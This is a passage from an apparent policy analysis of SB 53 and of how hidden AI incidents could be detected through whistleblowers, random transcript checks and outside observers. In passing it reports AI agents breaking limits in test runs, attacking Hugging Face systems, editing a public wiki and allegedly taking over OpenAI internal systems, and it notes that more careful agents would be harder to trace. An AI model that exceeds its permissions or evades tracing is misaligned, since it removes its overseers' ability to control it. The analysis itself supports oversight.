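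A developer that gives evaluators free model access directly influences their chance of discovering an incident. Suppose an evaluator with access to the developer's full records has a 40% chance of finding a hidden incident. Concealing the incident then has an expected cost of $20.4 million, slightly more than the $20 million cost of reporting it. If the developer shares only half the relevant records and the chance falls to 20%, the expected cost of concealment falls to $10.2 million. Concealment is then cheaper than reporting, even if the developer never blocks a publication.

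### Whistleblowers, random checks and outside detection

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on managing critical risks and report a serious danger. Employees can sue, and if they show that their disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a danger may have no protection.

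Extending the protection to approved evaluators would be simple, and the law could still forbid employees from passing on trade secrets unrelated to safety. Rewards might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Even 30% of California's maximum fine for one violation is only $300,000, less than it costs to employ one specialist for a year, so rewards would have to come from larger penalties.

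Random checks work well for common misbehaviour but badly for rare events. In AISI's July test, agents broke the limits in 10 of 122 runs, and an inspector who read 20 runs chosen at random would have had about an 85% chance of seeing at least one violation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its investigation. If only one contained an incident, an inspector who checked a random million would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it. Picking whole test campaigns at random and scanning every transcript in each would work better.

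Outsiders can detect some incidents without the developer's cooperation. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, and Von Arx and Byrd found the wiki edits on the open internet. But outsiders cannot detect incidents that stay inside a developer's network, such as the agents' alleged takeover of OpenAI's internal systems. Detection can also depend on luck. About half the agents on the wiki had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and more careful agents would have been harder to trace.

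These methods are stronger together. Suppose employees have a 22% chance of exposing a hidden incident, random searches cover a fifth of test campaigns and catch everything in them, and outsiders have a 10% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.90) = 44%

That is above the 39% at which reporting becomes worthwhile, though no single method comes close. In practice, the chances are linked because a developer that frightens its staff may also restrict inspectors. The true figure would therefore probably be lower.
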